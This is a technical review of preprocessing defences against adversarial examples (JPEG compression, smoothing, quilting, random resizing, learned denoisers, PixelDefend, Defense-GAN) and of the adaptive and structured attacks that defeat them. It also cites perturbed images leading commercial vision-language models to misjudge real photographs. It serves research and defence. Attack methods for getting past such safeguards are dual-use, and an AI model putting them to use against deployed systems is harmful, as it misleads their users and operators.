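# Input preprocessing defences against adversarial examples, and how structured attacks defeat them

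## What adversarial examples are and how preprocessing is meant to stop them

An image classifier is a function f that takes the pixel values of an image x and returns a label, such as "stop sign" or "tabby cat". In modern systems, f is a neural network trained on many labelled images. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong but a person would still judge it correctly. The difference between the altered input and the original is called the perturbation. Researchers defeated spam filters with deliberate edits as early as 2004, as Serban, Poll and Visser recount in *Adversarial Examples* (2018). The term "adversarial example" dates from about 2014, when researchers studying deep networks found perturbations too small for people to notice.

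A preprocessing defence changes or screens the input before it reaches the network and leaves the network itself unchanged. Some preprocessors are ordinary image operations such as JPEG compression or blurring. Others, called purifiers, use a learned model of natural images to reconstruct a clean version of the input. Most preprocessing defences rely on an assumption about what attacks look like, and much of the research since 2017 concerns attackers who violate that assumption.

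Adversarial examples now affect commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, as well as laboratory classifiers. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used existing attack methods to compute small perturbations on publicly available models, then sent the altered images to commercial ones. When they altered photographs of eight historical events, including the Apollo 11 landing, Grok 4.2 called the events fake in 97.5% of trials and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 37.5%.

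### The attack problem

An attacker who wants any wrong answer looks for a perturbation d that solves the following problem:

maximise L(f(x + d), y) subject to ‖d‖_p ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label and L is a loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, and so instead minimises the loss for that answer.

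The constraint keeps the perturbation small, as measured by an l_p norm. The l_infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the l_2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. In an image of four values between 0 and 1, the perturbation (0.03, −0.03, 0.03, −0.03) has an l_infinity norm of 0.03 and an l_2 norm of 0.06. The perturbation (0.06, 0, 0, 0) has the same l_2 norm but twice the l_infinity norm. An l_infinity bound therefore limits how much each value can change but not how many values change, while an l_2 bound lets the attacker make either many small changes or a few large ones. The two norms can differ more in larger images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing every one of them by 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 256, gives an l_2 norm of about 12. Turning a single black pixel white gives an l_2 norm of only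 1.7 but an l_infinity norm of 1, the largest possible.

Most attackers solve the problem approximately by projected gradient descent (PGD). For an l_infinity bound it runs as follows.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the allowed distance of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Its sign gives, for each value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss.
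3. Move every value by a small fixed step in that direction.
4. Set any value that has strayed more than ε from its original back to the limit (the "projection"), and return to step 2.

With a limit of eight brightness levels and a step of two, a pixel that starts at 100 and always has a positive gradient reaches 108 after four rounds and stays there. For an l_2 bound, the attacker instead shrinks the whole perturbation to the allowed length.

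Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. This conjecture concerns networks whose gradients the attacker can compute, but a preprocessor may have no useful gradient or may act at random. Attackers handle the first case by using a differentiable stand-in for the preprocessor (BPDA), and the second by averaging over many random draws (EOT).

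### A preprocessor in front of the model

A defended system passes each input x through a preprocessor g before the model f, so it computes f(g(x)). Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, used this formulation for five image operations. Their preprocessor cleans every input, attacked or not, and the model receives only the cleaned version. A preprocessor can also be used to detect attacks. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, run the model on both the original image and a simplified copy, and reject the input if the two outputs differ by more than a threshold. Simplification should barely affect the prediction for an ordinary image but substantially change the prediction for an attacked one.

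Preprocessing is appealing largely because it is convenient. The main alternative, adversarial training, generates attacks during training and teaches the network to resist them, which takes a lot of computation and must be repeated for each new model. A preprocessor needs no access to the training process. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) note that *PixelDefend* can protect systems already in use because it passes the purified image to an unmodified classifier. The same advantage applies to agents that read web pages, since their operators often build on an open model and cannot control the images that third parties supply.

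Preprocessing can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) notes that the classifier's output on a preprocessed input, f(g(x)), may differ from its output on the original, f(x), even when nobody has attacked x. The loss of accuracy varies widely. In *MANI-Pure*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report a purifier that lowers accuracy only from 94.73% to 94.14% on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Xu and Evans's group found that a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, lowered a small ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 69.7% to 62.1%. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (2026) reports an average loss of 24.1 percentage points for one compact network over 14 preprocessing settings.

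How much g lowers the model's score depends on whether it destroys something the model needs. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested a purifier on questions about text in photographs. Shrinking each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels first, as the purifier's original pipeline does, lowered the score by 35.7 points. The drop was only 4.0 points when the purifier ran on overlapping tiles at the original resolution.

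Retraining the model on transformed images is a partial remedy, and it made the defences of Guo and colleagues far more effective. But preprocessing was appealing because it didn't require retraining, and even the retrained networks correctly classified only 65 to 70% of unattacked ImageNet photographs, compared with about 76% for the ordinary network.

### What the attacker knows, and how to keep score

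A white-box attacker knows both the model and the defence, while a grey-box attacker knows only the model. Guo and colleagues use "grey-box" this way, but Serban and colleagues use it for any partial knowledge. A black-box attacker knows neither and relies on queries, or on a substitute model whose adversarial examples may also fool the target, as they did for Zhang and colleagues. Labels in older papers may not match these definitions. Xu and colleagues attacked their classifier with white-box techniques but assumed, in their main tests, that the attacker was unaware of the preprocessor, so those tests are grey-box by the definitions used here.

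An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must defeat. Security engineers have long assumed that the adversary will learn how a mechanism works, so adaptive attacks are the natural test of a defence, but the test is easy to run badly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen published defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, although nearly all of them had been published with some adaptive evaluation.

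Clean accuracy is the share of inputs that a system classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack. A defence can itself lower clean accuracy. Many papers report an attack success rate instead of robust accuracy, usually measured only on inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. If a model has 80% clean accuracy and an attack succeeds on 75% of those correctly classified inputs, its robust accuracy is 20%.

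Robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack used to measure it. Lin and colleagues placed JPEG compression at quality 60 in front of an agent that chooses among five products on a web page. The compression reduced clean accuracy by only 3.0 points. Robust accuracy was 40.0% against a grey-box attacker and 8.3% against one who optimised through the compression. Even 8.3% is an upper bound, because a better attack might lower it further. *GateDrain* (2026), a study of systems that forward uncertain inputs from a small local model to a larger one in the cloud, separately reports the defence's apparent benefit against an oblivious attacker, any benefit that remains against an adaptive one, and the effect on clean inputs.

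### The pattern assumption

A preprocessor can help only if it affects attacks more than it affects ordinary content, so designers need a feature that distinguishes the two. The pattern assumption is that attacks carry a recognisable trace, and that an input is safe if the trace is removed or not found. This assumption usually takes one of four forms.

One is that the perturbation is small and fragile. The wrong answer depends on precise pixel values, which a mild disturbance can upset while leaving the picture intact. Guo and colleagues justify one of their defences by saying that perturbations "tend to be small and localized". *MissClick* (2026) describes an attack on models that turn an instruction into a click position on a screen. Light JPEG compression or a slight blur cut the attack's untargeted success rate from 75% to below 21% on one of these models. However, the attack did not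 account for either operation, and the paper warns that the result does not establish robustness against one that does. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* tested 14 settings, which on average changed fewer than 0.3% of the predictions on attacked images. This suggests that a small perturbation is not necessarily fragile, although the result comes from 500 images and a single network and is at odds with most other findings.

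Another form concerns frequency, which is how fast values change across an image. A sky that pales towards the horizon is low-frequency, while sharp variation from one pixel to the next is high-frequency. Huang and colleagues compared the spectra of clean and attacked images and found that they match at low and middle frequencies but differ at high ones. Their purifier therefore concentrates its noise where they expect the attack to be. *FMVP* (2026) builds a purifier for video on the same premise. The trace can even be visible. When Zhang and colleagues showed commercial models an image beside its altered twin and asked which one had been manipulated, the models chose correctly and cited high-frequency noise.

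A statistical argument for preprocessing is that adversarial examples are improbable under the distribution of natural data. It builds on an early hypothesis that they occupy rare "pockets" between natural images. Song and colleagues found that adversarial examples lie mainly in regions to which a model of the training images assigns low probability, and they proposed PixelDefend, which moves each input back towards more probable ones. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports an adaptive attack that reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

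Finally, a defender may expect the altered region to look conspicuous. This is a natural assumption when defending against an adversarial patch, a printed sticker or pasted square that may look like anything but covers only part of the scene. It also works for changes to individual pixels. Xu and colleagues tested attacks that changed at most 0.5% of an image's pixels, some of them by about 90% of the full brightness range. A 2 by 2 median filter, which discards isolated outliers, restored the correct label in 85% of cases.

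### Two questions about the trace

All of these premises began as observations about attacks that existed at the time. The attacks tested often do carry the trace, but a defence meant to withstand an intelligent opponent needs a trace that every successful attack must carry. Spectra from existing attacks cannot establish this, however many are collected. Mądry and colleagues argued in 2017 that resistance to known attacks gives no guarantee, and that a guarantee requires the loss to stay low for every perturbation in the allowed set.

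The attack problem gives no reason to expect a trace, because its constraint limits only the size of the perturbation. A wave of amplitude ε satisfies an l_infinity bound of ε whether it completes one cycle across the image or a hundred, so the allowed perturbations include both smooth and rapidly varying ones. Ordinary PGD tends to produce rapidly varying ones because it updates each pixel using the sign of that pixel's own gradient, without tying it to its neighbours. An attacker can tie neighbouring pixels together, but whether a smooth perturbation can then change the label depends on the model and the bound, and must be tested by experiment.

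Fragility fails in an even simpler way. Suppose that g rounds every pixel to black or white. Xu and colleagues observe that an attacker can set each pixel to either 0.49 or 0.51, producing an image that looks uniformly grey, and that rounding will turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker wants. Here a tiny difference survives the preprocessor and comes out at full strength. (Their own detector, which compares outputs before and after rounding, would catch this particular trick easily.)

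Lin and colleagues recently tested SSNI, a purifier that estimates from each input how much noise to add before denoising. For product photographs with a smooth, low-frequency perturbation, the estimate was only about 1% higher than for clean photographs, so SSNI treated the two almost identically. Across all their grey-box attacks, SSNI kept a robust accuracy of 56.7%, while a fixed noise level that reduced accuracy on clean images by the same amount kept 75.0%. Purification therefore gave some protection, but trying to recognise the attack made it less effective.

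### Structured attacks

A structured attack coordinates its changes across the input instead of choosing them freely pixel by pixel. The changes may be smooth, geometric, coloured, localised or semantic. Some structured attacks stay inside an l_p bound. Most defences claim to resist any change within a bound such as 8/255, so a faint shading that stays within it disproves the claim if it fools the defended model.

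Other changes fall outside the bound. Shifting a picture by one pixel changes every value along a sharp edge between black and white by the full range, giving an l_infinity norm of 1, although hardly anyone would notice the difference. Rotations, strong colour changes, stickers and images redrawn by a generative model can also exceed the usual limits. A robust accuracy measured at 8/255 is valid for changes within that bound, but a defender cannot use it to judge robustness to changes outside it.

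An attacker has little reason to respect the bound. Serban and colleagues note that in most deployments no person inspects the inputs, and they ask why security research should insist on tiny perturbations. Mądry and colleagues adopted the l_infinity bound as a stand-in for perceptual similarity and called for fuller notions of it. Changes that exceed the bound need another check, such as human judgement or LPIPS, a learned distance meant to follow human judgements of similarity. Lin and colleagues allowed changes of up to 64/255 and had two people classify the altered product photographs. Both people together were at least as accurate on these as on the clean ones.

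## Compression, rounding and smoothing

The earliest preprocessing defences apply an ordinary image operation to every input. JPEG compression is the most studied of these operations. Its rounding step can erase one perturbation but strengthen another of similar size.

### How JPEG compression works

A defender compresses each incoming image as a JPEG file and decompresses it again before the network receives it. Compression runs as follows.

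1. Convert the red, green and blue values into one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. Shrink the colour channels, because people see fine colour detail poorly.
3. Cut each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and apply the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block, which turns its 64 pixel values into 64 coefficients.
4. Divide each coefficient by its own step size, taken from a table of 64 steps, and round to the nearest integer.
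5. Store the integers without further loss.

Decompression multiplies each integer by its step and adds the waves back together. The losses come from shrinking the colour channels and, mostly, from rounding. The JPEG standard, which ISO/IEC (1993) published, defines the DCT as

S(v,u) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ s(y,x) cos((2x+1)uπ/16) cos((2y+1)vπ/16)

where the sum runs over all 64 pixels, s(y,x) is the value in row y and column x, and C is 1/√2 at zero and 1 otherwise. Each coefficient measures how strongly the block contains one wave pattern, with u half-cycles from left to right and v from top to bottom. The coefficient with u = v = 0 gives the block's average brightness. With u = 1 and v = 0 the pattern is a gentle shading from one side to the other, and with u = v = 7 it is close to a checkerboard.

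The standard's sample table for the brightness channel has a step of 16 for the average, 11 for the gentle left-to-right shading and 99 for the near-checkerboard. ISO/IEC derived these steps from experiments on what people can see, and offered them as examples, not defaults. A comment in *MJPEG quantization tables*, part of the widely used video program FFmpeg, describes the resulting quality as "good", or "very good" if the steps are halved. In common JPEG software, a quality setting of 50 uses the table as printed and 75 halves the steps. The steps suit the human eye, but a neural network may well be sensitive to different details.

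### What rounding does to a perturbation

Suppose an attacker adds 20 to a JPEG coefficient that was zero. If the quantization step is 99, dividing by it gives 0.2, which rounds to 0, and the change disappears. If the step is 11, dividing gives 1.8, which rounds to 2 and is decoded as 22. In the image, the first change is a fine pattern that reaches about 5 brightness levels, and the second is a soft shading that reaches about 3.5. Both fit within a limit of eight levels, but JPEG erases the fine pattern and slightly strengthens the shading.

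JPEG rounds away a change to a zero coefficient if the change is smaller than half the quantization step. With the sample table, it therefore erases the near-checkerboard pattern up to an amplitude of about 12 brightness levels, but the left-to-right shading only up to about 1.

Coefficients that are not zero behave differently, because rounding can enlarge a small change as well as erase it. With a step of 16, a coefficient of 35 becomes 32, but 41 becomes 48. If the attacker moves the coefficient from 35 to 41, rounding turns a change of 6 into a change of 16. A move from 33 to 39 would be erased, because both values round to 32. When a coefficient is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding boundaries, a change of 6 crosses a boundary with probability 6/16 and then becomes 16, so the average change is still 6.

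Rounding thus does not, on average, shrink perturbations to coefficients that range widely over many steps. It protects coefficients close to zero, which in photographs are mostly the high-frequency ones. The JPEG defence therefore relies mainly on the frequency form of the pattern assumption. Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks*, point out that the low-frequency part of a perturbation remains, and that compression harsh enough to remove it also damages the picture. As they increased the compression, accuracy on attacked images rose and then fell. They proposed compressing the background more than the main object, because the perturbations they examined covered the whole image. Attackers later exploited the low frequencies.

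### The early JPEG experiments

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether attacks survive being printed and photographed, and also tested simpler transformations. They measured a "destruction rate": of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, the share that the transformation returned to the correct label. One of their attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, while the others take many small steps. With ε at 16 brightness levels, blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed as many as 80 to 90% of the many-step attacks. FGSM images survived most often. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that many-step attacks find subtler perturbations, which a transformation disrupts more easily.

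Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) noted in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, the first study devoted to JPEG, that image collections such as ImageNet consist of JPEG files. A perturbation probably moves an image out of the set of JPEG images, and recompression might move it back. This is the statistical form of the pattern assumption, with JPEG images as a crude substitute for natural images. Their network classified 58% of clean images correctly. FGSM with ε at one brightness level reduced this to 23%, and compression at quality 75 raised it to 48%. With ε at ten levels, compression raised accuracy only from 9% to 17%.

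As a control, they also took the changes that JPEG had made to each attacked image, shuffled them among the pixels and added them to that image. Accuracy was 7%, compared with 48% for real compression. The recovery therefore depended on where JPEG made its changes, and an equal amount of disturbance in random places did not help.

Other attacks are far more fragile. DeepFool looks for the shortest path across the boundary between two labels, and the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W), in its usual setting, looks for the smallest perturbation that makes a wrong label score higher than the right one. *SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) tested both on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, along with FGSM and its many-step version, which could change each pixel by up to four brightness levels. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

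| Preprocessor | No attack | C&W | DeepFool | Many-step FGSM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 10.3 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 75.0 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 44.0 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 62.4 | 55.8 |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 | 71.1 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 60.1 | 51.1 |
| Median filter, 5 by 5 | 58.5 | 58.2 | 58.1 | 53.6 | 49.7 |
| Total variation denoising, strongest setting | 69.1 | 68.7 | 68.7 | 62.4 | 53.6 |
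| Shield | 72.1 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 65.6 | 59.3 |

Quality 100 is the mildest JPEG compression available, yet it undid almost all the damage from C&W and DeepFool. Das and colleagues attribute the recovery to the removal of high frequencies. A simpler explanation is that these attacks stop just past the decision boundary, so nearly any disturbance pushes the image back across it. An attack that goes a little further avoids this weakness. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel, 2018) tested a many-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 15 brightness levels. The attack left accuracy at 1.6%. The mildest JPEG setting tested raised this only to 3.1%, and reaching 45.2% required much heavier compression.

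JPEG compression protects less well against larger perturbations. *Adversarial Example Defense via Perturbation Grading Strategy* (Zhu, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) reports tests on images that a network classified correctly without an attack. With JPEG compression as the defence, the network classified 47% of them correctly when FGSM changed pixels by two brightness levels, and 13% when it changed them by sixteen.

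Das and colleagues built a defence called Shield from these observations. It compresses each 8 by 8 block at a quality drawn at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80, so that an attacker cannot predict the rounding. It also retrains the network on compressed images, once for each quality, and the four resulting networks vote on the label. Shield had the best accuracy under both FGSM attacks, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.5 percentage points. However, Das and colleagues computed all the attacks on the original network, without compression or retraining. When Cornelius, Das and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019), Shield classified 17 of 1,000 attacked images correctly.

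### Wavelets and other ways to split an image

The DCT and wavelets are two ways to write an image as a sum of simple patterns. Each wavelet is a short ripple at a particular place, so a few of them can describe a sharp edge that would need many full-width waves. The JPEG2000 format compresses images with wavelets and avoids JPEG's visible block edges. When Aydemir and colleagues compressed images as far as their tools allowed, accuracy under FGSM with a perturbation of five brightness levels was 63.4% with JPEG2000 and 47.5% with JPEG, compared with 22.1% without compression. At matched levels of distortion, neither format was consistently better.

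Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018), in *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*, compared six such methods on 1,000 images. One was soft-thresholding, which moves every wavelet coefficient c towards zero by a fixed amount t and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that:

η(c) = sign(c) · max(0, |c| − t)

Soft-thresholding with t = 10 reduces a coefficient of 6 to 0, 50 to 40 and 56 to 46. A change of 6 therefore disappears if it stands alone but survives intact if it is added to a strong feature of the picture. JPEG's rounding can enlarge a change, but soft-thresholding never does.

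It also reduced accuracy on clean images the least, from 95.6% to 91.1%. JPEG at quality 23 reduced it to 88.3%, and a low-pass filter, which suppresses all high frequencies, reduced it to 85.5%. Principal component analysis, which keeps only the patterns that account for most of an image's variation, reduced it to 79.6% when applied to whole images and 73.0% when applied to small patches. Against attackers who knew the network but not the transformation, JPEG was usually the best of the six methods.

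Shaham and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the transformation, which was unusual at the time, and JPEG again performed best. But those attackers took only one gradient step. This is a weak attack even on an undefended network, so the result ranks the six methods without showing that any of them withstands an attacker who knows the transformation.

### Rounding and smoothing pixels directly

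Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values. An ordinary image has 8 bits, or 256 levels, per value. Guo and colleagues reduced this to 3 bits, which leaves eight levels about 36 apart. The defence relies on the perturbation being small enough to round away, as a change of a few levels usually does. For example, a value of 40 and its attacked version of 48 both become 36. But 50 becomes 36 while 58 becomes 73, so a change of 8 grows to about 36. If pixel values are evenly spread, a change of 8 pushes roughly one in five across a boundary. Rounding therefore turns a faint perturbation everywhere into a strong one in about a fifth of the values, and the average change stays the same. This usually spoils an attack that did not anticipate it, but an attacker who knows the boundaries can choose which values cross them.

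Gaussian smoothing, or blurring, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, so it relies on the attack being high-frequency. In a row of pixels averaged with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, a perturbation that alternates between +8 and −8 cancels exactly, but one that adds 8 to every pixel passes through unchanged. Smoothing also degrades edges and fine texture in the picture.

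A median filter keeps edges sharper. If an attacker sets four of the nine pixels in a 3 by 3 window to any values, the median still lies within the range of the other five. The filter therefore works well against attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount. If the attacker instead raises all nine pixels by 8, the median also rises by 8. A larger window tolerates more outliers but removes more detail from the picture, as the 5 by 5 results in the table show.

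### Total variation minimisation and image quilting

Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The row (100, 100, 100, 100) has a total variation of 0. Alternately adding and subtracting 8 gives a flickering row, (108, 92, 108, 92), with a total variation of 48. A row with a single step, (100, 100, 108, 108), has a total variation of only 8. Reducing the total variation while staying close to the original image therefore removes flicker and keeps large, clean edges.

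Das and colleagues applied this to whole images. Guo and colleagues added randomness by first dropping about half of the pixel values at random. They then looked for the image z that solves

minimise ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

where x is the input, M is 1 for each value kept and 0 for each value dropped, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and λ sets how strongly the method favours simple images. The first term ties z to the kept values, and the second fills in the gaps as simply as possible. This discards half of the attacker's changes outright and smooths the rest. It relies on perturbations being small, local and rapidly varying. A broad shading would survive, because the kept pixels all carry it and it adds little to the total variation.

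Image quilting replaces every pixel of the input with pixels from clean photographs. Guo and colleagues collected a million patches of 5 by 5 pixels from clean ImageNet photographs. For each patch of the input, the defence finds the most similar patches in the collection, picks one of them, and joins the chosen patches along seams that hide the edges. The defence relies on the collection being unlikely to contain the structures found in attacks. But the attacker's pixels still determine which patches count as most similar, so the attacker can influence the result indirectly.

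### The ImageNet tests of 2017

Guo and colleagues tested these two methods alongside JPEG, bit-depth reduction and cropping. For cropping, they cut 30 random 90-by-90-pixel squares from each image, enlarged them and averaged the network's predictions, assuming that an attack depends on its exact position and scale. They attacked the network with FGSM, its many-step version, DeepFool and C&W. Without a defence, FGSM succeeded on 80 to 90% of images and the other attacks on nearly all.

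In the first experiment, each transformation processed images before they reached an ordinary network whose details the attacker knew. The network correctly labelled 40 to 60% of attacked images with cropping, and 30 to 40% with total variation minimisation or quilting. The best possible figure was 76%, the network's accuracy on clean images.

Next they retrained the network on transformed images. The table shows the percentage of images that these retrained networks classified correctly when the average l_2 norm of the perturbations was 6% of the image's own. In the first three rows, the attacker had access to the retrained network but not the transformation. In the last row, the attacker had access only to the ordinary network.

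| Transformation | No attack | FGSM | Many-step FGSM | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 65.4 | 49.5 | 43.9 | 44.9 | 41.1 |
| Total variation minimisation | 66.3 | 31.4 | 41.0 | 44.7 | 48.4 |
| Quilting | 69.7 | 39.6 | 33.2 | 34.5 | 30.5 |
| Quilting, attack computed on the ordinary network | 70.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 65.2 | 64.1 |

Quilting looked almost immune when the attacker did not have the retrained network. When the attacker had that network but still knew nothing of quilting, accuracy was 26 to 34 points lower. Much of the apparent protection had therefore existed because the attacker did not know about the retraining. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction were weak defences in this harder test.

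Guo and colleagues also compared their defences with a network trained on adversarial examples. Under DeepFool, that network scored 1.8%, while each of their three transformations scored at least 34%. They acknowledged that the comparison was uneven, because the attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained network but had no access to the transformations.

None of these attacks took the transformation into account. Neither did those in the original tests of Shield or in the tests by Kurakin, Dziugaite, Aydemir, Zhu and their respective colleagues. Such tests show how a defence performs against an attacker who is unaware of it, which is realistic when someone reuses adversarial images made for another system. They give only an upper limit on robust accuracy against an informed attacker.

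Guo and colleagues expected total variation minimisation and quilting to hinder an informed attacker, because both methods are random and have no convenient gradient. They thought median filtering was a weak defence because an attacker can compute gradients through it. Within months, other researchers had found ways around the randomness and the missing gradients.

### Random resizing and padding

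*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed a defence that discards almost none of the image. It enlarges a 299 by 299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a black 331 by 331 frame, which gives 12,528 possible combinations. Each pixel of the perturbation therefore reaches the network in a slightly different place from the one the attacker planned, and the defence relies entirely on the perturbation being too fragile to survive this. With the defence in place, the networks still correctly classified 97 to 99% of the clean images they had classified correctly without it.

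Against attackers unaware of the defence, it raised one standard network's accuracy on C&W examples from 0% to 96.9%. In a smaller test, enlarging the image by a single pixel was enough to reach 97.8%. FGSM was again harder to counter, with accuracy rising only from 33.0% to 52.4% when the attack could change each pixel by up to ten brightness levels.

Unlike most designers at the time, Xie and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence. An attacker who optimised against a single fixed size and position did no better than one who was unaware of the defence. Another looked for a perturbation that worked across 21 combinations of size and position at once. Using C&W, this attacker reduced the standard network's accuracy to 62.9%, although the 21 combinations were less than 0.2% of those possible. Xie and colleagues considered an attack on all 12,528 combinations computationally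 impossible, but an attacker using EOT needs only a random sample of them.

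## Denoisers and generative models that clean the input

Blurring and JPEG compression apply the same fixed rule to every image, but other preprocessors are neural networks that learn to clean images. Gu and Rigazio proposed such a defence in 2014 and tested it on handwritten digits. Some of these networks train on pairs of clean and attacked images, while others train only on natural images and learn what those look like.

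### A denoiser guided by the classifier

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained a network to remove perturbations from ImageNet photographs. They attacked 30,000 training images in seven ways, using FGSM and its many-step version with limits of 1 to 16 brightness levels. The obvious aim for such a denoiser is to bring each pixel of its output x̂ close to the clean image x, by minimising

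L = ‖x̂ − x‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. By this measure the denoiser did well. For attacks of 16 levels, it cut the pixel error from 0.044 to 0.016. But the classifier's accuracy on these images was 13.8% with the denoiser and 14.4% without it. A cruder denoiser left more than twice as much pixel error and reached 36.7%, although it also lowered clean accuracy from 76.7% to 58.3%.

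To find out why, Liao and colleagues traced the remaining error through the classifier's layers. It was small at the input but grew from layer to layer. Near the output, it was almost as large as the error from the original attack and much larger than the error from random noise.

As a simplified example, suppose one unit of the network adds up 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of +1 or −1. Random errors of size 0.1 mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 10. If every error has the same sign as its weight, nothing cancels and the total is 1,000. Gradient attacks choose signs this way. A denoiser that shrinks each pixel's perturbation from 1 to 0.1 without changing its sign therefore leaves errors that look negligible but still add up to 1,000.

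Liao and colleagues replaced the pixel-level loss with

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

where f_l is the classifier's response at layer l. They used either the last convolutional layer or the logits, which are the scores that the network converts into probabilities. The classifier stays fixed and only the denoiser learns. This loss penalises a leftover error according to its effect on the classifier, however small the error is in the image. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly. The attacker computed the attacks in the middle two columns on the defended classifier, in some cases together with two other networks, and those in the last column on a different network.

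| Defence | No attack | 4 levels | 16 levels | 16 levels, different network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 41.0 |
| Denoiser with pixel-level loss | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 55.7 |
| Denoiser guided by the logits | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 72.2 |
| Adversarially trained network | 76.9 | 69.8 | 58.0 | 62.0 |

The guided denoiser's output was further from the clean image than the attacked image was. The denoiser tends to subtract more than the attacker added, and it makes further changes that push the classifier towards the right answer. The same denoiser also protected a ResNet that was not used in its training. A version of the defence came first among 107 teams in a 2017 competition, where it faced attacks submitted by other teams.

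Liao and colleagues called their main tests white-box, but acknowledged in a footnote that "oblivious" would be more accurate because the attacks ignored the denoiser. An attacker who knows about the denoiser can treat it and the classifier as a single network and compute gradients through both, and later attackers defeated the defence this way. The denoiser also depends on its training examples, which were made with FGSM and its many-step version. Liao and colleagues expected training on a wider range of attacks to improve it.

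### Searching for a more natural image

PixelDefend avoids this dependence because its model trains only on clean images. Song and colleagues used PixelCNN, a network that estimates the probability of an image one value at a time:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

PixelDefend looks for the most probable image within a fixed l_infinity distance ε_defend of the input. An exact search would take far too long, so PixelDefend works through the image row by row. For each colour value, it picks the most probable value within the allowed range, given the values it has already cleaned. With ε_defend at 16 levels, a value of 108 can become anything from 92 to 124. In a smooth patch of sky where the surrounding values are 100, the 108 will probably become 100.

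A limit that is too small leaves the perturbation in place, while one that is too large lets every image drift towards the same highly typical picture.

Random noise of the same size as an attack also made images improbable under PixelCNN, although it lowered an ordinary classifier's accuracy by only five points. A low probability therefore suggests that something has disturbed the pixels, but it is weak evidence that the disturbance misleads the classifier.

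Song and colleagues reported that PixelDefend raised an ordinary ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 46% under the strongest of several attacks. The attacks were bounded at 8/255 and included FGSM, its many-step version, DeepFool and C&W. The defence lowered accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%. Their headline figure of 70% came from combining an adversarially trained network with a variant of PixelDefend that they tuned using knowledge of the possible attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* later found that PixelDefend did not make an adversarially trained classifier any more robust.

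Song and colleagues had also tried to attack the purifier and classifier together. The gradients vanished in the long chain of computations, and 100 attack images that took ten hours to compute did not fool the system. This showed only that their way of computing the attacks had failed, but they took it as evidence that such attacks are hard to find.

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, discarded the input's pixels entirely. Their defence uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator G turns a short random vector z into an image, while a second network learns to tell the generator's images from real ones. For each input x, the defence searches for the vector that solves

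minimise ‖G(z) − x‖₂²

Defense-GAN runs gradient descent on z from several random starting points to find the generator output G(z) closest to the input x, then gives the classifier G(z) in place of x. A perturbation can affect the classifier only if the generator can produce it or if it changes which output is closest. This process also removes legitimate detail that the generator cannot produce, including whole objects.

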